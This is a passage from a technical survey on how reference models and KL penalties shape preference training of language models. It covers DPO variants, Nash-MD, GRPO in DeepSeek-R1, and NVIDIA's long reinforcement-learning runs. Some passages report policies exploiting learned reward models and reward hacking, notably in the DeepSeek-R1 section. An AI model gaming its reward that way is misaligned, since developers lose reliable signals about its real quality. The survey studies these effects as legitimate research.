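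Their algorithm, Nash-MD, forms a mixture m_t of the current policy π_t and the supervised model π_0:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_0(y)^(ητ)

where τ is the penalty strength and η, in this case, a learning rate. The mixture has two roles. It is the reference for the KL penalty, and it is also the opponent that the next policy tries to beat:

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ m_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ m_t))

P(y ≻ m_t) is the probability that a person prefers y to a response from the mixture.

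This reference moves at every step but always stays tied to the supervised model, whereas an averaged reference loses that tie over a long run. If each response had a fixed score s(y) instead of a changing preference, the update would converge to π_0(y) exp(s(y)/τ), rescaled to sum to one. This is the usual optimum for a fixed reference at strength τ, and it agrees with the earlier result for He and colleagues' two-sided penalty. Moving the reference changes how training reaches the solution but does not change the total constraint.

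Munos and colleagues prove that the final policy approaches the equilibrium of the penalized game. Many older methods guarantee this only for an average over all past policies, which would take a lot of memory to store for a language model. With a suitable learning rate, the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound is loose in practice, at about 12.5 nats for the values used in their experiments (τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps). It also assumes exact updates, which a neural network can't perform.

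#### The version used for language models

For language models, Munos and colleagues used a simplified version of the algorithm with a fixed reference, the supervised model. The penalty measures divergence from this model, and the mixture only supplies the opposing response. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) describes the algorithm the same way.

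They justify the change with a short calculation, in which the mixture is π^(1−b) π_0^b and is held constant while taking the gradient. At the current policy, the gradient of the KL divergence from the mixture is b times the gradient of the divergence from π_0, because the term that compares the policy with itself has zero gradient. For a single gradient step, the two references are therefore interchangeable once the penalty strength is adjusted. The references would differ only if training took several steps before updating the mixture.

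The same reasoning explains why a reference that copies the policy before every gradient step would have no effect. A moving reference must lag behind the policy to restrain it, and the averages in WARP and J-BOND lag because they include earlier policy weights.

Munos and colleagues trained T5 models to summarize Reddit posts and used the much larger PaLM 2 as judge. The policy's opponent ranges from the policy itself at b = 0 to the supervised model at b = 1. The policy trained with b = 0.125 did best. PaLM 2 preferred its summaries to those from pure self-play 59 percent of the time, and to those from training against the supervised model 84 percent. They recommend values from 0.125 to 0.375, although b = 0.25 was practically tied with self-play, at 50.4 percent.

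They also tried an opponent with averaged weights. With a decay of 0.999, the resulting policy won 44.5 percent of comparisons against self-play. With a decay of 0.9995, which gives older weights more influence, it won 36.2 percent. The penalty in these runs still used the supervised model, so the results are not evidence against averaged references. They do suggest that when one model serves as both reference and opponent, as in J-BOND, the best decay for one role may not be the best for the other.

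The b = 0.125 policy also won 60 percent of comparisons against a conventional policy trained with a reward model. Munos and colleagues caution against concluding from this that their approach is better, because the two policies learned from different models of human preference and they had not tuned either method thoroughly.

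## 2024 to 2025: Choosing and replacing the reference in offline preference training

In the methods covered so far, the policy generates new responses throughout training, and the KL penalty applies to them. Offline preference training instead uses a stored set of prompts, each with two responses and a label for the better one. The most widely used method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. The reference is part of DPO's loss and affects how much the policy learns from each pair, although there is no separate KL penalty.

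### From the KL objective to a loss on pairs

DPO starts from the exponential tilt, solved for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Any policy is therefore optimal for some reward, and β log(π/π_ref) is known as its implicit reward. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the remaining steps. DPO assumes that people prefer response y_w to response y_l with probability σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the log Z terms cancel. Fitting the policy to the labels then means minimizing

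−log σ(β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref))

Here Δ_θ is the policy's margin, log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), and Δ_ref is the reference's margin on the same pair.

Each gradient step raises the policy's margin, Δ_θ, in proportion to a weight, σ(−β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref)), where Δ_ref is the reference's margin. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, the weight is initially 0.5 for every pair, and it shrinks as the policy's margin rises above the reference's. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the reference as a way to weight the data.

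The β/n rule for hard replacement still holds in the ideal case. Suppose people prefer y_w 73 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the policy's margin is 10 nats above the reference's. If the policy then becomes the new reference, minimizing the loss on the same labels raises the margin by another 10 nats.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the two stored responses. The policy can lower the loss while making both responses less likely, as long as the worse one falls faster. The lost probability goes to unlabelled responses, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones. In practice, the probabilities of both stored responses usually fall during DPO, which is why over-optimization can occur without an explicit reward model.

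### TR-DPO: moving the reference during training

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, proposed updating the reference during DPO training. They call the method TR-DPO, after the trust-region methods it resembles. The soft version averages the current policy into the reference after every step, at rate α. The hard version replaces the reference with the current policy every τ steps.

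Their argument for doing this concerns the curvature of the loss. Let s = −β(Δ_θ − Δ_ref). The second derivative for one pair is

σ(s) ∇²s + σ(s)(1 − σ(s)) ∇s ∇sᵀ

At the start s is 0, and the two coefficients are 0.5 and 0.25. When s reaches −4, both have fallen to about 0.018 and the loss is nearly flat. Gorbatovski and colleagues hypothesize that if both stored responses have been losing probability until then, the decline will be hard to reverse with further training. Copying the policy into the reference returns s to 0 and restores the curvature.

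The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that the restored gradient will push probability back toward the stored responses. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that lowering β also keeps s near 0, yet their DPO runs with small β were the ones that over-optimized. Lost curvature is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The predicted effect did appear in a toy problem. A tiny recurrent network learned three short action sequences and then trained on a single preference between two of them. Over 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved some probability to sequences outside the pair. With a moving reference (α = 0.6 or τ = 8), the preferred sequence gained probability and the outside sequences lost it. IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss, behaved the same way. KTO, another variant, did not over-optimize in this problem with a fixed or moving reference.

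#### The Pythia sweeps

The first language-model experiments used Pythia 2.8B with β = 0.05. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO and DPO responses to 500 test prompts from each of two datasets, one of helpful and harmless dialogue and one of Reddit summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that TR-DPO won and lost, with ties left out.

| Setting | Dialogue: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
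| α = 0.1 | 40.0 / 37.8 | 41.2 / 48.6 |
| α = 0.5 | 42.8 / 35.4 | 44.4 / 46.4 |
| α = 0.6 | 42.4 / 32.4 | 46.6 / 41.2 |
| α = 0.8 | 39.2 / 41.6 | 19.0 / 75.4 |
| τ = 64 | 29.6 / 51.0 | 30.4 / 59.6 |
| τ = 256 | 41.0 / 35.0 | 42.4 / 44.8 |
| τ = 512 | 41.8 / 34.2 | 47.4 / 42.0 |
| τ = 1,024 | 42.8 / 34.6 | – |

Replacing the reference very often worked badly, as the β/n rule would suggest. The dialogue run lasted about 1,256 steps, so replacing it every 64 steps (τ = 64) gives 19 replacements and, in the ideal case, a final penalty strength of 0.05/20 = 0.0025.

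The summarization results are weaker than they look. The run lasted only about 573 steps, so with τ = 512 the reference changed once, about 60 steps before the end. The learning rate was already low by then, so the change probably had little effect. The two best of the twelve settings had p-values of 0.049, which could easily occur by chance across that many comparisons. The dialogue result for α = 0.6 is much stronger, with p = 0.0007.

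The chosen settings also did not transfer reliably to larger models. At 6.9 billion parameters, TR-DPO lost to DPO on both datasets with α = 0.6 but won on both with τ = 512. At 12 billion, both versions won on dialogue and narrowly lost on summaries.

The soft-update results are also puzzling. With α = 0.6 at every step, the reference trails the policy by less than two steps, which should loosen the penalty far more than copying the policy every 64 steps. But α = 0.6 beat DPO and τ = 64 lost heavily. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the soft update as happening only once every several gradient steps. The results would make more sense if the experiments updated the reference that way.

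#### Llama 3

The gains were larger with Llama 3 8B. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the base model first on example conversations and then on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 preference pairs. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with GPT-4's own. They measured the win rate, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. DPO scored 18.2 percent, the soft version 27.3 and the hard version 27.7. When they started from Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3 instead, the scores were 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8, in the same order.

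These runs used α = 0.8 and τ = 32, with about 14 replacements in 478 steps. Very frequent replacement was thus harmful for Pythia but nearly optimal for Llama, so τ = 512 is a poor general default. In the Llama sweep, τ = 256 reached only 20.3 percent, while values below 16 made training unstable.

The size of the gain is uncertain, because the DPO scores came from an earlier paper and the sweep that favoured these settings used AlpacaEval 2 itself. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, in which TR-DPO raised the length-controlled score from 24.3 to 31.8 for the Llama 3 base model and from 40.9 to 46.7 for the instruction-tuned one. Two Mistral 7B models gained 2.3 and 1.4 points. The improvement therefore seems real but varies a lot by model.

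### Quality at equal KL divergence

All these comparisons use the same β for DPO and TR-DPO. Because replacing the reference loosens the penalty, TR-DPO could score higher only because its model moves further from the original, and DPO with a lower β might improve as much. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on the dialogue data at several values of β and plotted quality against KL divergence from the original supervised model. GPT-4 rated responses to 150 provocative prompts on a scale of 1 to 10 for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness.

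At low divergence, the methods scored about the same. As divergence grew, DPO's quality began to fall while TR-DPO's kept rising to a higher peak. IPO and KTO showed the same pattern. Training did not optimize GPT-4's score, so these results are better evidence about the frontier than the reward curves for Elastic Reset or WARP. They also agree with Ackermann and colleagues' finding that replacing the reference can improve true reward in ways a smaller β does not.

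The improvement is modest. All the scores in the DPO comparison are between about 6.3 and 7.1, and Gorbatovski and colleagues chose α = 0.6 and τ = 512 partly because those settings did well on the same quality measures. The divergences range from only about 0.05 to 0.40, so they are probably per-token averages and can't be compared directly with the sequence-level figures in earlier sections.

TR-DPO's improvement may come from moving less probability to text outside the dataset. DPO at β = 0.01 and TR-DPO at β = 0.03 drifted equally far, but TR-DPO kept both the preferred and the rejected responses more probable. It produced better responses even though it had suppressed the rejected ones less. Its responses were also generally shorter at the same divergence. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.01, however, the policy began repeating words.

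Moving the reference did not noticeably damage other abilities. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning tests, the supervised Llama 3 model averaged 64.8, and all three DPO versions scored between 71.1 and 71.3. The instruction-tuned model's average rose from 74.7 to between 75.7 and 76.1. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, fell, but by about as much with a fixed reference (from 44.9 to 39.5 with DPO) as with a moving one (to 40.0 or 38.4 with TR-DPO). These runs lasted under 500 steps, so they don't show what happens after much longer training.

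### Penalty strength and stronger references

Developers who keep the reference fixed still have to choose which model to use and set β. Liu and colleagues varied both, using two supervised 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and the other, Tulu 2, based on Llama 2.

When each policy used its supervised starting model as the reference, lowering β improved both policies until their performance dropped abruptly. The Mistral model scored 14.0 percent on AlpacaEval 2 at β = 0.1, the value its developers had used, then 16.3 at 0.01 and 12.4 at 0.005. Tulu 2 peaked at 10.5 with β = 0.02, fell to 7.9 at 0.01, below its score before preference training, and produced degenerate text at 0.005. Comparing a new method with DPO at a standard β can therefore overstate the new method's benefit.

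Part of the deterioration occurs in individual tokens. At small β, the policies gave a few tokens far lower probabilities than the reference did, most of all the end-of-response token, and wrote longer answers. For one token, an average log-probability difference of −10 means a probability about 22,000 times lower. A constraint on whole responses can permit changes this large in individual tokens.

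Liu and colleagues also removed the reference from the loss, leaving the policy's own log-probability as the implicit reward. This is equivalent to rewarding entropy, or using a uniform distribution as the reference. At its best β, the Mistral policy scored 12.8 with an average response length of 745 tokens, while DPO scored 16.3 with an average of 359 tokens. This result does not rule out methods that replace the reference with another constraint, such as length normalization.

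They then kept each starting model but used a stronger model as the reference. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scores 20.6 on its own and Llama 3 70B Instruct scores 34.4. The table gives the best AlpacaEval 2 score across values of β.

| Starting model | Before DPO | Own supervised model as reference | Mistral Instruct as reference | Llama 3 70B as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
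| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Liu and colleagues found that each policy did best with a reference from its own family that was stronger than the policy, even when the other reference was stronger still. They suggest that the reference must resemble the policy. That is plausible, but two policies and two references are too few to establish it.

In both successful cases the best β was 1, which was about 100 times the best value with the supervised model as the reference in one case and about 50 times in the other. With a large β, the loss trains the policy to add little to the reference's margins, so the policy mainly learns to match how the reference ranks the stored pairs. Some of the gain may therefore come from imitating the reference. The Mistral policy came close to its reference's score but did not exceed it.

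### A trained model as the reference for a fresh start

Developers who don't have a stronger model to use as the reference can train one. Pan and colleagues train a policy with DPO or a reference-free method, then return to the supervised model and train it again on the same data, with the first trained policy as the reference. This combines a full policy reset with a hard replacement of the reference. Restarting from the supervised model doesn't change the optimum, which is the same as in an ordinary second round with the new reference.

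The gains were consistent but small, averaging 2.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Extra training alone does not explain them. When DPO produced the new reference, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B improved from 10.5 to 12.5 and the instruction-tuned version from 36.3 to 39.3. Two passes of DPO with the original reference and the same compute gave 11.0 and 35.2. But this control changes neither the reference nor the starting point between passes, so it doesn't test whether the restart mattered.

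The second run usually worked best with a larger β than the first. For Qwen2.5 7B, the best values were 0.005 in the first run and 0.2 in the second. In the ideal case, the two tilts add up to 1/0.005 + 1/0.2 = 205, equivalent to a single run at β = 0.0049. The second run therefore barely changes the optimum, and any gain has to come from the path training takes.

Pan and colleagues attribute it to the weights on the pairs. Pairs that the new reference ranks correctly by a wide margin get high weights in the restarted run, while pairs that the first run failed to learn get low weights. When they split the data in half, a reference trained on the same half as the policy did slightly better than one trained on the other half (13.9 against 12.9, and 14.1 against 13.8). Liu and colleagues had tried a similar restart with Mistral and found a smaller gain. Only one of five values of β beat the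 model used as the reference, by about half a point.

### References that rank the pair wrongly

The same weighting can also stop the policy from learning. Yuan and colleagues consider pairs on which the reference gives the worse response a higher probability, so Δ_ref is negative. Suppose β = 1, Δ_ref is −3 and the policy has raised its margin to −1. The policy still favours the worse response, but the pair's weight has dropped to 0.12 because the policy's margin is 2 nats above the reference's. Liu and colleagues measured the result at β = 0.1, where the Mistral policy's implicit reward ranked 72 percent of held-out pairs correctly but its actual probabilities ranked only 49.5 percent correctly.

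A better reference only partly solves this. Yuan and colleagues found that even a Llama 3 model already trained on preferences misranked about 45 percent of the UltraFeedback pairs. Length may explain some of these misrankings, because preferred responses are often longer and longer responses usually have a lower total probability.

Their method, HyPO, clips negative values of Δ_ref to zero and otherwise matches DPO. In a controlled run on Llama 3 8B, the share of pairs that the policy's probabilities ranked correctly rose from 55.9 to 60.4 percent, and HyPO's answers beat DPO's 55.9 percent of the time. The main AlpacaEval result, 34.7 against DPO's 24.3, also depends on a stronger reference and an extra margin that the policy must achieve. In the ablation, clipping alone accounts for about half of the average improvement.

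Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is wrong and the reference correctly favors the other response, clipping makes HyPO train the policy more strongly toward the error. The clipped margins also may not correspond to any single reference distribution, so the loss no longer clearly derives from a KL-regularized objective.

### Several rounds of preference training

Preference training often runs in rounds, with the latest policy as the next reference. One version, sDPO, splits a fixed dataset into parts and trains on them in turn. Iterative DPO instead collects new responses from the policy and has a judge or reward model label them. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) uses rounds of increasing difficulty and resets the reference after each because this returns the penalty to zero, though the policy's drift from its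 original weights remains.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, tested how label errors affect this process. They compared two choices of reference, the latest policy and a weighted average of all policies so far, with weights learned from the preference data. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on dialogue data for three rounds. After each round, a 13-billion-parameter reward model labelled new responses, and they flipped a random share of the labels. GPT-4.1 Nano then judged how often each policy beat the supervised model.

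| Flipped labels | Latest policy: rounds 1, 2, 3 | Merged policies: rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |

Replacing the reference improved the policy in all three rounds when the labels were clean. When 10 percent of the labels were flipped, the policy peaked in round two, and its win rate on prompts from a different dataset fell from 57.4 to 51.1 percent in round three. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that pass from each policy into the next reference.

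That explanation is incomplete because each round had fresh random flips, and in the control theory of Vieillard and colleagues, independent errors average out over successive updates. The policy may instead have memorized individual flipped pairs, which a guarantee about averages would not cover.

Merging helped, but the gain depended on how the policies were weighted. In round three at 10 percent noise, the latest policy reached 59.7 percent, a simple average 63.7 percent, and the learned weights 68.4 percent. Earlier policies keep some influence on a merged reference, much as they do on an averaged one. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a different safeguard, replacing the reference between phases only if a candidate model passes a score check on sampled prompts.

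Fu and Xue did not keep the first reference for all three rounds in any run, so their results show that a merged model can beat the latest policy as a reference, but not that either beats the original supervised model. The closest test is Pan and colleagues' two-pass control. Keeping the first reference did worse there, but that experiment reused one dataset and restarted the policy.

### Which effects depend on the offline loss

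Several of these results depend on features that online reinforcement learning doesn't share. In DPO, the reference scales the learning signal from each pair, so a misranked pair can stop contributing to training. In PPO or GRPO, the reference adds a penalty but doesn't shrink the reward's contribution, so training can still make a response more likely if its reward is high enough. The arguments for restarting with a trained reference or clipping Δ_ref therefore don't apply directly to online reinforcement learning.

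Leakage of probability to unlabelled responses also works differently in online training. The policy samples any response that becomes common and the reward function scores it, so training can correct a bad one. That gives less reason to expect TR-DPO's gain to carry over. But if the reward function overrates the response, training on it makes it even more common. Ackermann and colleagues' online results are therefore better evidence than TR-DPO's for replacing the reference in reinforcement learning.

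Tulu 2's success with Llama 3 as its reference also depends on using a loss over whole responses. The two models tokenize text differently, but DPO still works because it compares the total probabilities they assign to stored responses. The usual online penalty compares the models token by token, so it needs a shared vocabulary.

The β/n rule, the sensitivity to β, and the limit on what tilting the reference can produce do carry over, because they come from the shared objective.

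### References that lack the wanted behaviour

In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) examined that limit with PPO, GRPO and DPO. Developers often distil a large model into a small one, then train the small one on preferences with the distilled model as the reference. Distillation tends to drop rare behaviours. If it drops one that developers want, the policy seldom samples that behaviour, and the penalty discourages adopting it. Cha and Cho propose training the larger model on preferences first and distilling afterwards.

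In online training, sampling is probably a greater obstacle than the KL penalty, unless the reference gives the behaviour zero probability. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to one in two adds about 6.2 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty is only 0.62 units of reward, but finding the behaviour once would take about a million sampled responses. Stored preference pairs can avoid this problem if another model or a person wrote the rare response.

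If DPO starts with the policy as a copy of the reference, every pair has an initial weight of 0.5. Cha and Cho argue that the gradient vanishes when the reference gives the preferred response very little probability, but this starting weight means that it does not vanish at the start. It fades later, as Yuan and colleagues describe, once the policy favors the preferred response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference does.

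The first experiment used a mixture of eight clusters of points in place of text, with a reward for producing points near one of them. The larger model had six clusters and the distilled one had three or four. Over 20 random seeds, preference training before distillation gave higher reward and more consistent results with all three algorithms, and training the distilled model for longer did not bring it to the same level. Strong penalties sometimes gave the distilled model broader coverage, but its samples missed the target.

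The language-model experiment used SmolLM2 models with 360 and 135 million parameters. Training the larger model first again gave higher reward, with both PPO and DPO. But the two procedures differ in the starting model, its size and the reference, so the experiment doesn't show that the reference alone caused the gain. The reward also favoured text to which a low-temperature copy of the larger model assigned high probability, so it rewarded common text rather than the rare behaviours that distillation tends to remove.

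## 2024 to 2026: Replacing or removing the reference in reasoning training

Developers train models to reason by giving them mathematics, programming and logic problems and rewarding them when a program confirms the answer. These runs can last thousands of updates, and by the end the policy may write far longer responses than the starting model did. Some developers periodically replace the reference with a copy of the current policy, while others remove the KL penalty. In the ideal case both approaches produce the same result, so any advantage of replacing the reference must come from its effect during training.

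### What a checkable answer changes

For the reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek used a program to check the answer and its format instead of a learned reward model. DeepSeek reports that it had seen policies exploit learned reward models in large-scale training, and that retraining these models would have taken more computing power and complicated the process.

Checking answers with a program weakens one of the main arguments for a fixed reference. OpenAI's early papers used the penalty partly to keep responses where the reward model was accurate. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution doesn't become less accurate as the policy drifts. Automatic checks can still be wrong, since a weak set of tests can pass a faulty program. To guard against this, DeepSeek prepared its programming data by selecting generated tests that exposed flaws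 in incorrect submissions.

But the checker's reward depends almost entirely on the answer. Suppose the starting model writes two kinds of correct solution in a ratio of three to one. Both earn the same reward, so the exponential tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps the ratio, however small β is. Without the penalty, any mixture of correct solutions is optimal, including one that drops the rarer kind. Hard replacement keeps the ratio only if the optimization in every round is exact. If noise in the first round shifts the ratio to nine to one, the new reference carries that shift into the next round.

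Checking whether an answer is correct does not constrain the language of the response. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one response despite the KL penalty. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for staying in the target language, which slightly reduced performance.

DeepSeek-R1 also needed learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, which no program can check. DeepSeek used these preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking. It therefore did not rely on the reference alone to prevent overfitting to the reward model.

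### The reference in GRPO

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), including an iterative version that replaces the reference during training. This version has three nested loops. The outer loop copies the current policy into the reference. The middle loop copies the current policy into the sampling policy and generates a group of responses to each question. The inner loop updates the policy on those responses, with the KL penalty as a separate term in the loss.

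DeepSeek used β = 0.04, sampled 64 responses per question and made one update per batch. With only one update, the policy being trained was still identical to the policy that had sampled the responses when the gradient was computed, so clipping never took effect. This left the KL penalty as the only explicit restraint on the policy.

Two rounds of this procedure significantly improved a 7-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, with most of the gain in the first round. However, DeepSeek also retrained the reward model on the policy's latest responses, mixed with 10 percent older data, so the experiment doesn't show whether replacing the reference helped. DeepSeek said it worked in rounds because the old reward model might no longer be good enough to supervise the new policy.

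DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no reward model to retrain. *DeepSeek-R1* reports 10,400 training steps with β = 0.001 and a new reference every 400 steps. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and updated the policy on 512 of them at each step, so the sampling policy changed every 16 steps.

That makes 26 periods, separated by 25 replacements of the reference. By the β/n rule, the final policy would match one trained with a fixed reference at β = 0.00004, although the rule is only a guide for GRPO's loss. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent over the run. DeepSeek attributes a jump around step 8,200 to doubling the maximum response length at that point. The nearest scheduled replacements were at steps 8,000 and 8,400.

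The first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used the same β and replacement interval. Its clipping range was unusually wide, with ε = 10. The upper limit, 1 + ε, allows the probability ratio to reach 11, and the lower limit, 1 − ε = −9, has no effect because the ratio cannot be negative. DeepSeek found that a narrower range cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance, while a wider one could make training unstable.

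The model's training also included supervised stages. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes how DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 800,000 selected samples before the last reinforcement learning stage. That stage began from a new supervised model, so supervised fine-tuning, as well as replacing the reference, changed the policy's behaviour between stages.

### Why a fixed reference might stall a long run

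DeepSeek says it replaced the reference because a policy trained for thousands of steps can move far from its starting model. The regular updates were meant to allow exploration while keeping training stable. In the ideal case, though, a fixed reference at β = 0.001 is too weak a constraint to stall training. Raising the success rate from p to 100 percent requires a KL divergence from the reference of only log(1/p) nats. If the starting model succeeds once in a million attempts, that is 13.8 nats, for a penalty of 0.014 units of reward, while a correct answer earns 1.

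Real policies drift further than this minimum because training also changes wording, length and other traits that have little to do with correctness. An average divergence of 0.05 nats per token over a 10,000-token response adds up to 500 nats. At β = 0.001, the KL penalty is then 0.5, half the reward for a correct answer.

How much a KL penalty discourages long responses depends on its form. PPO usually applies the penalty at the sequence level, which DeepSeek points out can discourage long responses. GRPO applies it at the token level and doesn't penalize the policy for choosing to continue.

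GRPO's penalty also stops pulling harder once the policy is far from the reference, because its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, as Tang and Munos showed. Each token has a logit, the score that the network converts into a probability. For token a, the average push on the logit is

β [π_ref(a) − π(a)]

This push can never exceed β, whereas under the ordinary KL gradient it grows with the log-ratio between the two models. So under GRPO, the measured penalty can keep rising while its influence on the policy levels off.

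A run could still stall if the reward signal fades. When all 16 responses to a question are correct, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so only the KL penalty, which pulls the policy toward the reference, contributes to the update for that question. As the policy gets more questions right on every attempt, the penalty makes up more of each update. Copying the policy into the reference removes the pull, but it returns as soon as the policy changes again.

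### Kimi k1.5: a new reference at every iteration

In *Kimi k1.5*, Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) replaced the reference at every iteration with the current model, which also generated the responses. They reset the optimizer each time, which fits their treatment of each iteration as a new problem.

Here the reference is inside the main loss. In the notation used so far, Huang and colleagues give it as

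[r(y) − r̄ − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]²

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt. At the optimum, reward minus β times the log-ratio equals β log Z for every response, and Kimi k1.5 can use the average reward in place of that constant.

The substitution is accurate only when β is large. If half the responses are correct, the average r̄ is 0.5, while the exact constant is 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues show that using the average has the same effect as adding a second penalty, proportional to the square of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which keeps the policy closer to the reference than the tilt would. The β/n rule therefore probably overstates how far several iterations move the policy.

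At the first gradient step of an iteration, the log-ratio is zero, so the reference has no effect. It constrains only the later steps on the same batch. The previous policy played the same role in MPO.

### "Scaling Up RL": eight runs in sequence

*Scaling Up RL* gives the most detailed account of replacing the reference model over a long run. NVIDIA's researchers started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses to write out its reasoning. They trained it with GRPO on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using roughly 16,000 GPU-hours.

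They set β to 0.0001, a tenth of DeepSeek's value, and sampled 16 responses per prompt for most of the training. Programs scored all the responses, giving mathematics and science answers 0 or 1 and programming answers the fraction of tests they passed.

Replacement didn't follow a fixed schedule. The researchers monitored scores on a validation set, along with KL divergence, entropy (how varied the policy's outputs are) and response length. When scores fell sharply or stopped improving, they could perform a "hard reset", which copied a recent policy into the reference and cleared the optimizer's memory. The training became a sequence of eight runs:

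| Run | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four task types, responses limited to about 8,000 tokens | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Hard reset, same settings | Scores rose again while response length stayed fairly steady |
| 3 | Instruction-following data added | Responses suddenly grew longer as the model repeated answers and failed to stop |
| 4–5 | Penalty for responses that did not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
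| 6–7 | 32 responses per prompt, with two hard resets | Scores and response length rose again |
| 8 | 16,000-token limit, 16 responses per prompt | Small gains on hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

By the end, the model had improved on its starting point by 14.7 percent in mathematics, 13.9 percent in programming and 54.8 percent on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of tag. The researchers decided when to intervene using a validation set that included parts of the final benchmarks, so the final scores may be somewhat inflated.

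#### What happened around the resets

The change from run 1 to run 2 is the clearest evidence that a hard reset helps, because the data and settings stayed the same. When the researchers continued run 1 without a reset, its score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. After the reset, training recovered and kept improving. The researchers also used resets at other points, when progress stalled and the KL divergence from the reference suddenly rose.

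This comparison doesn't show which part of the reset helped, because the researchers never tested replacing the reference and clearing the optimizer state separately. The optimizer, AdamW, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and takes smaller steps where the squared gradients have been large. After a burst of large gradients, it can keep taking small steps for hundreds of updates. Clearing these averages ends this immediately, so it might have revived training even with the old reference.

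The description is unclear about whether run 2 began with weights from before or after the drop. If they came from before, the reset also undid some of the policy's drift, much as a policy reset would.

The researchers attribute this to the KL term increasingly dominating the loss and making updates smaller. But a term can make up most of the loss while contributing little to the gradient. GRPO standardizes rewards within each group, so the positive and negative advantages cancel and the reward part of the loss starts each batch near zero, even when its gradient is large. With this estimator and β = 0.0001, the penalty's average gradient on any logit is at most 0.0001, while typical advantages are around 1.

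#### The effect of a small penalty

An ablation suggests that even this small penalty had an effect. With standard GRPO and no penalty, entropy collapsed early in training as the policy settled on a narrow set of outputs. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.0001 slowed the collapse, as did raising the upper clipping limit or adding an entropy bonus that switched on when needed.

The reversed gradient may explain why such a small penalty could help. Unlike the ordinary KL divergence, the reversed KL divergence heavily penalizes a policy for dropping responses that the reference would produce. The reference can therefore preserve variety that the policy is losing. Replacing the reference would weaken this effect if the policy had already become less varied, because the new reference would have lost the same responses.

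The final recipe combines the penalty with the higher clipping limit. The ablation tested each separately, so it doesn't show how much the penalty adds once the clipping limit is higher. It also tracks entropy and doesn't show that the penalty improves final accuracy.

### ProRL v2: scheduled replacement without clearing the optimizer

NVIDIA's later *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* replaces the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence spikes or validation scores stall, but keeps the optimizer state. The policy trained for more than 3,000 steps from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting model, and its scores were still improving.

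ProRL v2 shows that a long run can continue without clearing the optimizer each time the reference is replaced. It doesn't show that clearing was unnecessary in the earlier recipe, because ProRL v2 also changed other parts of training. It standardizes rewards over the whole batch, limits most training to 8,000-token contexts, and periodically penalizes long responses, for example for 100 of every 600 updates.

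ProRL v2 also estimates the KL penalty differently, as half the squared log-ratio between the policy and the reference. The gradient grows in proportion to the log-ratio, up to a cap of 10, so an old reference can pull much harder on the policy than it can under GRPO's estimator. Replacing the reference may therefore reduce this pull more in ProRL v2.

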